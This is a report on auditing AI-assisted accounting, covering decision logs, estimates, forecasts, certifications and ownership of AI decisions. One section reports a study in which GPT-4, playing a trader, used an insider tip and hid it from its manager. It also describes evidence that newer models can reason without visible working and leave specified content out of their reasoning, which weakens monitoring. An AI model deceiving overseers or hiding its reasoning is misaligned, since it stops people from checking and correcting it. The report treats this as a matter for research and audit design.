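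The survey checks studies for five elements a reviewer could use to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, the stated reasoning, a link from the order to its purpose, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. The most complete studies record only three. The researchers call their coding provisional, partly because they could read only summaries of some studies. The survey covers trading research rather than accounting products, which may keep better logs than published experiments do.

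Auditors will want AI to help them read these logs, but that could add more AI-written claims to the evidence. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues propose that ordinary software keep the records, rerun decisions and reconcile accounts. A separate AI, preferably from a different family of models, would be able to read the results but not change them. It would draft findings that cite specific records, and a person would check those records before signing off.

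Suppose the second AI writes, "The agent expensed the invoice because it could not find the contract." Under this design, the second AI has to cite the failed search. If the log shows that the agent never searched, the person can reject the finding in a few seconds. If the search did fail, the record supports the claim that the agent could not find the contract, but not the claim that it expensed the invoice for that reason. The design is a proposal, and Ren and colleagues report no test of it.

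Records of events and a model's conclusions are easy to confuse, even within one log. In the sample log that Cheng and colleagues publish, most lines record events, such as a request to a model. One line is a model's conclusion that the condition for requesting a person's approval has been met, because an earlier line shows that the email exists. This line looks just like the events around it, but an auditor should check the earlier line before accepting the conclusion.

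### Whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and accounting software may also ask for a short explanation of each entry. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that reading a model's written reasoning gives people a valuable chance to notice when it intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible.

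Experiments in finance give reasons to be cautious about a model's own account of why it acted. In *Strategic Deception*, an older study that Ren and colleagues describe, GPT-4 played a trader who had received an insider tip. In most runs it traded on the tip, and it usually concealed this when it reported to its manager. AlMarri and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary task, classifying financial data, and found that the models' explanations of which inputs mattered didn't match the inputs that had driven their answers.

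A faithful explanation doesn't make a decision acceptable. In Lee and Park's 2026 study of AI agents that set prices, the model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than a competitive market would allow. An accounting agent could likewise report accurately that it had copied last year's treatment, even though that treatment was wrong.

The newest evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

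Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take the student about six. Choosing an account for a software subscription is far easier, so a model could do it without leaving any reasoning for an auditor to read.

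Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often it happens in normal use. An AI's explanations of routine invoices may well be accurate most of the time, but an auditor can't tell from the text alone which ones aren't.

### An AI's rationale compared with a recalculation

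Suppose the AI explains its draft by saying, "Software subscriptions support current operations, so company policy treats the cost as an expense of the period." An auditor can check whether the policy exists but can't tell from this explanation how long the subscription lasts.

An accountant with the contract can instead recalculate this year's share of the cost, which is $30,000. Anyone can repeat this calculation, even if the model that drafted the entry no longer exists. It is much better evidence of whether the entry is right than the rationale is. But it doesn't explain why the AI made the mistake, which the auditor would have to investigate by examining the tool calls and rerunning the model.

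The recalculation can still be wrong if the accountant has the wrong version of the contract. If an amendment moved the start date to 1 November, only two months fall in this year, so the expense is $20,000 and the prepaid cost is $100,000. The system record therefore needs to include each document's version as well as its name.

A rationale is more useful when it contains claims that someone can check. For example, if the rationale is "Clause 3 sets a term of 1 October to 30 September, so three of the twelve months fall in this year", an auditor can read the clause and repeat the arithmetic. The conclusion then no longer depends on the AI's explanation.

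An accrual that an AI system estimates from emails and past bills is harder to recalculate, because two careful accountants might make different assumptions and get different amounts. The rationale may be the quickest way to learn what the AI assumed, but the auditor still has to find the emails and compare the accrual with the invoice when it arrives.

### What detailed logs cost

Storage is probably the smallest cost. If each record takes up 2 megabytes, a company with 40,000 invoices a year needs 80 gigabytes a year, and seven years of records would fit on one ordinary disk.

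Confidentiality is a bigger problem. A full log copies contract prices, bank details and sometimes salaries into a second place, where more people may be able to read them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, with links to a more restricted store, and recording who looks at the evidence. But a hash can only confirm that a document is unchanged, so if the company deletes a contract, nobody can recover its terms from the hash. Hashes of simple data can also reveal information, because someone could hash every plausible salary and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

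Privacy law may require a company to delete personal data from a log designed to be permanent. If the company stores the data separately and keeps only its hash in the chain, it can delete the data without breaking the chain, but it loses the evidence. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between detailed logs and data protection but do not resolve it.

Existing rules only partly cover how long to keep the logs. According to Ren and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months. US broker-dealers must store electronic records in a form nobody can overwrite, or be able to recreate anything that someone changes or deletes. Neither rule settles whether a firm must keep an agent's instructions, retrieved documents and reasoning.

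Keeping the log for six months would not be long enough for the software invoice. If the invoice arrived on 1 October 2026, $90,000 of the cost becomes an expense in 2027, and auditors may not examine that year's accounts until February 2028, 16 months after the AI drafted the entry. A sensible minimum would be to keep each log until auditors have finished auditing the last year the entry affects.

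Reading the logs also takes people's time. If an agent takes 30 steps for each invoice, 40,000 invoices a year produce 1.2 million log entries. At five seconds each, reading them all would take almost 1,700 hours. A reviewer who looks up one invoice by its posting reference would need two and a half minutes to read its 30 entries.

Someone can read the right log and still not find the cause. Ren and colleagues report that on Who&When, a test that uses failed runs by teams of AI agents, the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. An accountant who knows the business might do better on a single invoice.

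Structured fields make it easier to search for a pattern. If the service period has its own field, an auditor can list every draft above $50,000 where that field is blank, without asking an AI to interpret anything. When the dates appear only in the AI's written explanations, the auditor has to search 40,000 of them, and will miss the software invoice because its explanation contains no dates.

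## How estimates, forecasts and other recommendations are recorded

An auditor can check how an invoice was coded by following the ledger entry's posting reference back to the AI's draft, but a forecast has no posting reference. If an AI system predicts that customers will pay $550,000 in January, and the finance director puts off taking a loan because of it, the ledger will eventually show the January receipts, but nothing in it links them to the forecast.

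The audit firm RSM points out that AI can influence reported results without posting journal entries, by changing the data and assumptions behind those results. For example, a sales department's AI might recommend easier credit for new customers, which could increase next year's unpaid bills without the finance department knowing that the system exists. Bacudo reported the AICPA's advice to look for indirect reliance on AI, which covers cases like this.

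Recommendations often have no single right answer, so an auditor can't make up for a missing record by recalculating the figure, as they could with the software invoice. It is also easy to ask an AI system again, so a manager may generate five versions of a forecast, use one, and lose the other four when they close the window.

| Output | Example | Where it ends up | What governs the record |
|---|---|---|---|
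| Accounting estimate | The share of customers' debts that the company won't collect | The financial statements | Books-and-records law and ICFR |
| Internal forecast or proposed action | January's cash receipts, or advice to cancel a subscription | A budget, a contract or a decision to do nothing | Mostly the company's own policy |
| Advice to a client | Which fund a saver should buy | The client's investments | Financial regulators' rules |

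An output can move between these categories. A manager's sales forecast for the budget may later support the value of a factory in the financial statements, and auditors then have to test it as part of an accounting estimate.

### Choosing between a 2% and a 3% loss rate

Suppose customers owe a company $10 million on 31 December. Some of them won't pay, so the company deducts an allowance for expected losses. An AI system proposes a loss rate of 2%, which gives an allowance of $200,000. A manager chooses 3%, or $300,000, which lowers this year's profit before tax by another $100,000.

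Loss rate estimates of 2% and 3% could both come from the same data. If the rates for the past five years were 1.2%, 1.4%, 1.4%, 2.9% and 3.1%, the average is 2% over all five years and 3% over the last two. The better choice depends on why the loss rate doubled. If the company started selling to smaller, riskier customers and still does, 3% is more reasonable. If one unusual bankruptcy caused most of the increase, 2% may be closer.

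A note saying "rate changed to 3%, management judgement" gives an auditor nothing to test. A useful record would include:

- the AI's original 2%, with its data, calculation, instructions and model version
- the manager's 3% and the reason for it, such as a sales report showing that small customers now account for 40% of sales, up from 10%
- the $100,000 effect on profit
- any evidence against the change, such as a recent fall in late payments
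- the name of the decision owner and the date of approval

The evidence against the change matters because a higher allowance isn't always more accurate. A company might set aside too much in a good year, then release the excess to improve its profit in a bad year.

### What auditors must test under AS 2501

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, auditors of public companies can audit an estimate like this allowance by testing the company's process, developing their own expectation, looking at what happened after year-end, or combining these approaches.

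An auditor who tests the process has to evaluate the method, the data and the significant assumptions. If the company has changed its method, the auditor must find out why and decide whether the change is appropriate. With AI, the method can change without anyone at the company deciding that it should. For example, after a supplier's update, the system might start averaging two years of losses instead of five, which would raise the allowance by half. The update would explain why the allowance changed, but it wouldn't justify the new figure.

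Auditors apply the usual tests of accuracy and reliability to the data and check whether its source has changed since the previous year. An AI agent that searches the web for economic forecasts may use a different source each time, so the company needs to record which one the agent used.

An assumption is usually significant if a small change in it has a large effect on the estimate, or if it is open to manipulation. The loss rate meets the first test, since each tenth of a percentage point changes the allowance by $10,000. The company must have a reasonable basis for the assumption and, if it chose from a range, for that choice. Five years of losses could be a reasonable basis, but an AI model's selection of 2% could not, because it gives the auditor no way to judge the number.

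Assumptions must also be consistent with those behind the company's other estimates. Inconsistencies are easy to introduce with AI because a manager may ask about each estimate in a separate session. The estimate of unpaid debts could then be based on a recession, and the valuation of a factory on strong growth. Each answer might look sensible to someone who reads only that one.

Some assumptions depend on what the company intends to do, such as sell a building within a year. Auditors assess such an intention by considering the company's past behaviour, written plans and ability to carry it out. An AI's statement that the company intends to sell adds little evidence beyond the board minutes it came from.

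#### Developing an independent expectation

Suppose the auditor calculates that a reasonable loss rate is between 2.5% and 3.5%, which puts the allowance between $250,000 and $350,000. The manager's figure is inside this range, and the AI's is $50,000 below the range. AS 2501 requires the range to include only reasonable outcomes and to have enough evidence to support it, so an auditor can't widen it just to fit the company's figure.

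If management used an AI model to estimate a 2% loss rate and the auditor got the same figure from that model, the agreement would be weak evidence, because the model could be making the same mistake twice. In 2025 guidance for auditors of smaller companies, PCAOB staff warned that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. A long, fluent rationale from an AI system could make this worse by giving auditors more confirming material to read.

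KPMG (2026) reports that some early adopters now use AI to write code for financial controls because the code, unlike the model itself, gives the same result every time. An AI system could write a short program that calculates average losses, and the auditor could verify the arithmetic by checking the program and running it again. Someone would still have to decide whether to average two years of losses or five.

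#### Using what happened after year-end

By late February, the auditor can see which customers have paid. Under AS 2501, later events are relevant to the extent that they reflect conditions on the date of the estimate. If a customer who owes $250,000 goes bankrupt in February and was already close to insolvency in December, the bankruptcy suggests that the allowance was too low. If the customer instead went bankrupt because a fire destroyed its only factory in January, the bankruptcy is much weaker evidence of what the company should have expected on 31 December.

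### Running the model until it gives a welcome figure

A manager who wants a higher profit can rerun the AI until it proposes a low enough loss rate, then save that run and delete the others, all without overriding the AI. Suppose the model usually proposes a loss rate of about 3%, but one run in ten gives 2% or less. The manager has a 65% chance of getting at least one such answer in 10 runs, and an 88% chance in 20.

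The saved run would look normal, with real data, a plausible explanation and no human changes, so a search for overrides would miss it. Managers have always been able to try different assumptions in a spreadsheet until they liked the result, but an AI system also writes a new justification each time.

Changing the instructions has a similar effect. Asking the model to "assume that the economy recovers" may lower the loss rate more reliably than running the model again. The company therefore needs to keep every run and every version of the instructions, including those it didn't use. These records still won't include experiments that a manager runs on a personal account before entering only the successful instructions in the company's system.

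It is safer to choose the procedure before seeing any results. The company could run the model five times and take the middle answer. If one run in ten gives 2% or less, the middle answer would be that low less than 1% of the time. Anyone who wanted to depart from the procedure would have to explain why.

Auditors must also look for bias across all of a company's estimates. Suppose a company estimates unpaid debts, product returns, warranty repairs and unsold stock. Each estimate is within a reasonable range but makes profit $100,000 higher than the middle of that range would. If the materiality threshold is $300,000, no single difference is material, but together they add $400,000. If each estimate were equally likely to raise or lower profit, all four would raise it by chance only one time in 16. This pattern is a good reason to ask for the deleted runs, though it doesn't prove manipulation.

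### What to keep from an internal forecast

No auditing standard specifies what a company must record about an ordinary budget forecast. COSO's guidance on generative AI gives the most detailed advice. It treats forecasts and judgements as a separate type of use because they often inform important decisions. It recommends that qualified people review all material outputs, and that the company formally define who must sign off and above what threshold. A decision memo should then list the forecast's sources, the model version and the known limitations.

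A qualified reviewer of a cash forecast needs to know how customers actually pay, which may matter more than knowing how the model works. COSO also recommends a sensitivity analysis, which changes the main assumptions to see how much the result moves. If one large customer paying two weeks late would leave the company without cash, the finance director needs to know before turning down a loan.

#### Sources and the case of the outdated contract

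COSO wants every material output to cite its sources. In one of its cases, for example, a finance team used generative AI to model cash flow, and one scenario took a customer's payment terms from an old contract, which distorted the forecast of available cash. The company now requires all forecast models to take payment terms from a current, checked collection of contracts.

COSO gives no amounts, but the effect could be large. If the old contract allowed 30 days to pay and the new one allows 90, the forecast would count a $600,000 invoice dated 1 March as cash by the end of March, although the customer wouldn't have to pay until the end of May. A citation would have let a reviewer open the contract and see its date. Comparing the forecast with actual receipts would also have exposed the mistake, but only after the forecast payment date had passed.

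Citing the right source doesn't help if that source has stopped updating. In another of COSO's cases, a marketing team used AI to summarise competitors' activity. One data feed stopped after a supplier changed its software, but the system kept producing summaries, which left out a major competitor's new product. The team added backup feeds, automatic checks on how recent its data was, and human review of summaries used for campaigns or executive briefings.

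Internal forecasts can also end up in the wrong document. COSO describes an AI assistant that put unpublished financial forecasts in a draft letter to shareholders. The company reconfigured the assistant to block unpublished figures unless the investor relations team had validated them. A record of who may see and use a forecast would help reviewers notice this kind of mistake.

#### Recording disagreement

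When reviewers disagree about a forecast, COSO recommends recording the dissent and any contrary information. Suppose the AI forecasts $480,000 of receipts for March, and a credit manager objects that two customers have asked for more time to pay. If the finance director accepts the forecast anyway, the record should include the objection, the evidence for it and the director's answer, not just a note that the credit team was consulted.

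Dissent is useful to auditors when the forecast supports an accounting estimate, because under AS 2501 audit evidence includes information that contradicts management's position. It is also useful to the company. If the credit manager's objections prove right in eight months out of ten, the company should probably change the forecast or give the objections more weight.

People may be less frank if they expect auditors or lawyers to read what they write. A short factual objection, such as "customers A and B have asked for 30 more days", is easier to write than a criticism of the director's judgement, and easier to check later.

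### Comparing forecasts with results

COSO suggests measuring forecast accuracy by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). For each period, the company divides the size of the error, whether too high or too low, by the actual result, then averages these percentages. COSO also recommends comparing the forecast with one from a challenger model, a separate model that predicts the same thing. In this example, the challenger is a simple rule based on last year's receipts.

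| Month | Actual receipts | AI forecast | AI error | Challenger's forecast | Challenger's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $500,000 | $550,000 | 10% | $520,000 | 4% |
| February | $400,000 | $380,000 | 5% | $420,000 | 5% |
| March | $400,000 | $480,000 | 20% | $460,000 | 15% |

The AI's MAPE is (10% + 5% + 20%) / 3, or about 11.7%. The challenger, a simple rule, did better, with a MAPE of 8%. Three months of results are too few to justify replacing the AI, but they are enough to question what the company gains from the more complicated system.

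MAPE is the same whether a forecast is $50,000 too high or $50,000 too low. For a company short of cash, a forecast that is too high is much more dangerous. The company would want to track the AI's total overestimate of receipts separately, which was $110,000 over the three months.

The comparison works only if the company keeps the forecast it relied on. Suppose the AI updated its March forecast to $410,000 on 25 March, when most customers had already paid. If the system saved only the latest version, March's error would be 2.5% and the MAPE would fall to about 5.8%. The forecast would look twice as accurate, although the finance director used the earlier figure to decide about the loan.

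Companies also need to choose their error limits carefully. In one of COSO's examples, a company retrains its forecasting model or restores an earlier version when the error exceeds a set tolerance for two periods in a row. With a tolerance of 8%, the AI forecasts in the table would never trigger this rule, because February's small error comes between two large ones. A second limit for any single month, such as 15%, would catch March's error.

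### Why a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision

Suppose an AI forecast gives a new product an 80% chance of selling well. The company would earn $100,000 if it does and lose $150,000 if it doesn't. Launching the product has a 20% chance of losing money, but the expected gain is 0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $150,000, or $50,000, so the launch is reasonable if the company can afford the loss.

When that happens, the record should let someone work out whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time. The outdated contract is a different case because the current contract was available when the team ran the forecast. Using the old one was a mistake, and would have been even if the customer had paid early.

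A company can judge an AI's forecasts better from many results than from a few. If the AI gives each of ten products an 80% chance of success, about two should fail. If the forecasts are right and the products don't affect one another, five or more would fail only about 3% of the time, so that many failures would give the company good reason to distrust the forecasts. It can do this calculation only if it saved the 80% figures before the products went on sale.

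A forecast can also change the result it predicts. If an AI system forecasts a cash shortage and the finance director responds by chasing late payments, the shortage may never happen. Comparing the forecast with the actual cash balance would then make the forecast look wrong, even though it was useful. The company therefore has to record what people did in response to the forecast, and should leave the months affected out of the accuracy figures or analyse them separately.

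### Advice to clients

Firms that give financial advice must supervise it and keep records, even when they use AI. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees securities brokers. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system and written procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's own rules. SEC Rule 204-2 requires registered investment advisers to keep written communications they send or receive about recommendations and advice, generally for five years. That requirement applies to communications, so it may not cover a draft recommendation that an AI system generated but nobody sent.

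The handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that a personal recommendation suits the client. Firms must also keep orderly records of their business, sufficient for the FCA to monitor whether they comply.

To show that advice was suitable, a firm needs to know what information the AI system had about the client. If the system recommended a share fund to someone who would need the money within a year, an answer may have been missing from a form, or the system may have made a poor recommendation despite having complete information. An adviser who replaces the fund with a savings account should keep the original recommendation and the reason for rejecting it, even where no rule clearly requires this.

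### What finance leaders report

In *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments*, published on 5 November 2026, O'Bannon (2026) reports that AI has moved beyond operational and analytical tasks into the estimates and judgements that external auditors review. A survey of 200 finance leaders in BDO's *Beyond adoption* (2026) points the same way. BDO asked about companies' use of AI in estimates, their readiness to explain the results and their documentation:

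- 99% said their organisation used AI to generate or inform at least one estimate or judgement that its external auditor reviews.
- 95% said they were very or somewhat prepared to explain AI-generated estimates and forecasts to their auditor and provide evidence for them.
- 49% said they had the documentation and processes to explain and substantiate all AI-assisted outputs.
- 86% were concerned that relying too much on AI could reduce human judgement.

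Even if everyone with full documentation felt prepared, at least 46% of respondents felt prepared without it. These leaders may find out what is missing only when an auditor asks for it.

The 99% figure is less informative because "generate or inform" could include anything from choosing a loss rate to summarising a lease, and one such use was enough to count. BDO's summary doesn't give the exact questions, the dates or the size of the companies. Its previous survey (BDO, 2025) covered 210 leaders of US companies with revenue between $250 million and $10 billion, so it left out small businesses. BDO also sells audits and advice on AI, which gives it an interest in finding a gap between adoption and documentation.

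In a survey by Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, 84% of executives in finance, audit and sustainability were at least somewhat confident that AI-generated material in an annual report would be accurate without human review (Accounting Today, *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*). Yet 26% said that internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. That figure excludes errors nobody found, and companies with better internal audits may report more errors.

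## Who answers for the decision, and how controls can show it

When an AI error reaches the published accounts, it may be hard to work out whose decision it was. One person runs the AI system, another decided what it may do, a third accepted the entry, and the chief executive and chief financial officer (CFO) certified the accounts. Companies may call any of these people the "owner".

### Four kinds of owner

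| Role | What this person controls | What they should be able to explain about the $120,000 software invoice |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | Access, updates and logs | Which model drafted the entry, and whether it was working as configured |
| Policy owner | Which entries the AI may draft or post, and up to what amount | Why an entry like this got as much or as little checking as it did |
| Decision owner | Whether this entry goes into the ledger | Why the cost belongs to this year or the next |
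| Certifying officers | The accounts as a whole and the controls over them | How they would have heard about an error like this if it had been material |

One person may have several of these roles in a small company, but in a large one they may belong to different departments, and it matters which department has each role. *When AI Writes the Number* (Sampath, 2026) describes an auditor asking who checks whether the tool that proposes accruals is becoming less accurate. Finance refers the auditor to IT, IT refers the auditor to the supplier, and nobody has an answer.

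Sampath, who manages finance projects at a Big Four consulting firm, accepts that IT can be responsible for hosting the model and connecting it to other software. But deciding what counts as a reasonable accrual, or how much review a large payment needs, requires accounting knowledge. The system owner can therefore work in IT, but the policy owner should come from finance.

### What the chief executive and CFO certify

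Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires the chief executive and CFO to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that:

- they have reviewed the report
- to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing that would make it misleading
- to their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects
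- they are responsible for internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, and have evaluated whether they work
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant control deficiencies, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls

The officers must report fraud of any size. If they learn that a finance director changed an agent's instructions to raise profit, they have to report it even if the effect was tiny.

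Section 906, in title 18 of the U.S. Code, adds a separate certification with criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the false certification is willful, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years.

An officer who doesn't know that the AI expensed 48 annual contracts in full hasn't knowingly certified a false report. But the officer has also certified that the company's controls bring material information to the people who sign. If nobody designed a control over the AI's entries, that statement is hard to defend, whatever the officer knew about the contracts.

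If misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, section 304 also requires the officers to repay bonuses and share-sale profits from the 12 months after the company first published the wrong figures. The section doesn't specify that the misconduct must be their own. An AI error without misconduct wouldn't trigger it, but separate stock exchange rules can require listed companies to recover bonuses after a restatement even if nobody did anything wrong.

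#### Internal certifications

No CFO can know about 40,000 invoices, so many companies collect internal certifications, often called sub-certifications, before the officers sign. For example, each branch's controller signs for that branch, and the corporate controller signs for the whole ledger. Section 302 requires controls through which others in the company make material information known to the officers. These forms are one way to do that, though the section doesn't mention them.

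A signature on an internal form can be as empty as one on a journal entry. If the form asks "Are you aware of any material errors?", a controller who has checked nothing can truthfully answer no. It is harder to answer these questions without looking:

- How many AI-drafted entries did your team change this quarter, and what was the largest change?
- Which AI agents can write to your ledger?
- Did anyone change their instructions or limits, and who approved it?

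### What could count as a reasonable basis for signing

Section 302 refers to an officer's knowledge but doesn't define how much checking that knowledge requires. Lawyers and consultants often say that an officer should have a reasonable basis for signing. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* recommends signing at the end of a process that is, among other things, rigorous and demonstrable. It also says that an officer should be able to give a basis for believing that each statement in the report is accurate and complete.

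Sampath argues that when people prepared the figures, this basis was a chain of employees who could each explain their judgement. A model can't do that, so the company has to provide the basis through the way it governs the model.

Sampath describes a recent client whose automated approval system passed transactions that met every threshold rule but had the wrong payment data, so the company overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others. The control had confirmed only that each payment followed the rules. Sampath doesn't name the client, give any amounts or make clear whether the system used AI, but the software invoice could pass in the same way.

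Suppose the CFO of the company with 40,000 invoices receives this summary before signing the annual report:

- AI agents posted 36,000 entries and drafted the other 4,000.
- Based on samples, errors in the posted entries misstate profit by about $60,000, and almost certainly by no more than $150,000.
- Reviewers checked the contract for every invoice above $50,000 and corrected 31 drafts.
- The supplier replaced the model in November, and the controller's team retested it before the December close.
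- The controller and a reviewer still disagree about a $70,000 accrual.

Even if the accrual is entirely wrong, these items total at most about $220,000, which is below the company's $300,000 materiality threshold. The CFO therefore has a basis for signing, at least for invoices, and knows which figures to question. A CFO who has heard only that "IT is handling the AI" has a much weaker reason to sign, because all they know is that nobody has complained.

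### What suppliers leave to the customer

Business software suppliers commonly disclaim responsibility for the customer's accounts in their contracts and cap their own liability, often at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a company that pays $30,000 a year for an accounting agent and spends $200,000 finding and correcting the agent's errors would bear at least $170,000 of that cost.

Some contracts also make the customer responsible for reviewing the output before using it. A company that posts entries automatically under such a contract may have little chance of recovering its losses from the provider. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier technological disasters, lists such review requirements among the ways organisations push responsibility onto others. Keeping a "human in the loop" moves liability to users and contractors, while providers disclaim the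 resulting harm.

SOC 1 reports on suppliers' controls usually list the controls that customers must operate themselves. Fulmore notes that the AICPA had not published guidance on AI in these reports as of August 2026. Fulmore advises companies to cover any gaps in a report with contract terms, their own controls and their own tests, and to record which of these covers each gap.

Insurance may not fill the gap either. Burke, who heads the Open Data Institute, warned accountants in July 2026 that insurers are adding exclusions for AI. Some exclusions depend on whether the AI's output counts as professional advice or a technology service. Burke thinks the organisation is responsible for decisions made with AI.

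### When a named reviewer only absorbs the blame

The main objection to naming a decision owner is that it may only settle who gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

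One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. An accounting reviewer whose screen shows only "software subscription, $120,000, matches invoice" has a similar problem.

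*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to a person who reviewed 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds for each over eight hours. The book argues that these approvals are evidence that the company designed its oversight badly, not that the oversight worked. Under the European data protection rules it discusses, the organisation remains accountable whoever clicked "approve". No court has yet decided how to divide responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviewed its work.

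Reviewers with no real power may also take less care. In the drone-supervision experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash. Holding someone responsible for entries they can't realistically reject may therefore protect the company's managers without making the accounts more accurate.

Elish's argument has limits that matter for accounting. It concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and Elish doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. For example, when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer's software. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault. Accounting errors also tend to surface slowly and leave records, so there is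 often time to find out who could have prevented them, although inside the company the reviewer's name is on the entry from the first day.

#### What would make ownership real

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe oversight as "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally in charge but can't exercise independent judgement in practice. They still want companies to name someone responsible for the whole system. They also want companies to test whether reviewers have enough time, expertise, evidence, authority and protection from pressure, and to decide in advance which failures will require shutting the system down. Their paper is a perspective piece, so it has no data on how often oversight is fictional or how well these remedies work.

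For the reviewer with 400 entries and four hours, this could mean a queue of 40 entries, which allows six minutes for each. The reviewer would also need access to the contracts and the right to hold back an entry at month-end without asking permission.

The company can check whether the reviewer's right to reject entries holds in practice. Suppose the reviewer rejects ten entries in a quarter and the controller posts nine of them unchanged. The controller may have been right about all nine, but the controller made those decisions and should be recorded as their owner, and a record that still names the reviewer as the approver is false.

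This kind of ownership takes a lot of reviewer time. At six minutes each, reviewing all 400 entries would take 40 hours, so the company needs more reviewers, a later close or fewer entries that need individual approval. A company that rejects all three options should name the manager who made that choice as the decision owner, since the reviewer had no say in it.

### Controls that connect decisions to people

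#### A named owner and a deputy

COSO recommends that each generative AI tool have a named owner who has "both the authority to make necessary changes and the accountability for their outcomes." It also warns that "assigning ownership without capability invites failure." A committee can advise the owner, but if five people share the job, each can assume that someone else looked at the error reports.

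The software invoice's reviewer should have a deputy, because the invoice could easily arrive while the reviewer is on holiday. COSO doesn't mention deputies, but without one, a colleague may borrow the reviewer's login or approve the entry without access to the contract. The deputy needs the same training and access as the reviewer, and the record should name whichever of them made the decision. When an owner leaves the company, any authority they gave an agent should lapse until a successor has read and agreed to it.

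#### Written limits and separate configuration

Without written limits, people can approve entries they were never meant to handle. COSO recommends defining posting authority by role. For example, a reviewer might be allowed to approve entries of up to $150,000, with larger ones going to the controller. The agent needs its own limits, and the software should enforce both sets.

Limits can fail if the AI decides who reviews what. In one of COSO's examples, an AI system that matched internal audit work to reviewers sent a project to a junior employee because someone had mislabeled staff expertise. The manager in charge then added a second check before the system routes high-risk work.

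COSO's separation of configuring from approving also protects these limits. A company with two accountants may not be able to fully separate the two jobs, but its outside accountant could review a list of configuration changes every month.

#### An identity for each agent

The easiest way to connect an agent to the ledger is often to give it an employee's login. The ledger then records the agent's entries under the employee's name, so an auditor can't tell which of them did the work. The agent also gets all of the employee's permissions, which might include creating suppliers, and the company can't block the agent's access without locking out the employee too.

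*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, treats an agent as separate from the user it acts for. For each action, the system should record who requested it, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, which tool it used, and on whose authority. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible person, from delegation, which gives the agent temporary permission to act. That permission expires automatically unless the owner revokes it first. An accounting agent's permission to post journal entries could likewise expire on the last day of each quarter.

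According to *AI Identity* (2026), current methods of tracing authorisation work when a person authorises one agent directly. But if that agent passes work to a second agent, which passes it to a third, no system in commercial use can prove who authorised the final action. Until one can, a company could allow only one agent to write to the ledger and make that agent's owner answer for everything it accepts from the others.

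Finding all the machine accounts that need owners is a large job. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, a company with 500 employees has over 40,000 machine identities. Most belong to ordinary software and never touch the financial records, so a finance department can start with the few that can change the ledger or the supplier list.

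The US has no finished standard for agent identities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from February 2026, describes a possible project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST was still presenting its next steps in November.

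#### Reasons for accepting and overriding

If a reviewer changes the account the AI chose and gives no reason, nobody can tell later whether the change was a correction, a mistake or an attempt to alter the profit. COSO recommends attaching the reason for each override to the transaction. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people justify important decisions in their own words, which takes more thought than picking "reviewed" from a list.

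Companies often forget to ask why someone accepted an entry. Asking makes most sense when the amount is large, the AI was uncertain or the treatment differs from last year's. Requiring a reason for every routine entry, such as a phone bill, would produce thousands of notes that say "OK". The reason should be something an auditor can check, such as the contract's dates, rather than "agreed with AI".

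#### Escalation and the power to stop

If a reviewer corrects the entries for three annual contracts in a week but tells nobody, the agent will keep making the same mistake, and a less careful colleague may approve the fourth. COSO wants companies to define who must hear about an incident and how quickly. A company might require reviewers to report any repeated error to the policy owner within a day, and to tell the CFO, before the next report, about anything that could be material. This reporting path has to reach the certifying officers, because they must disclose significant deficiencies to the auditors.

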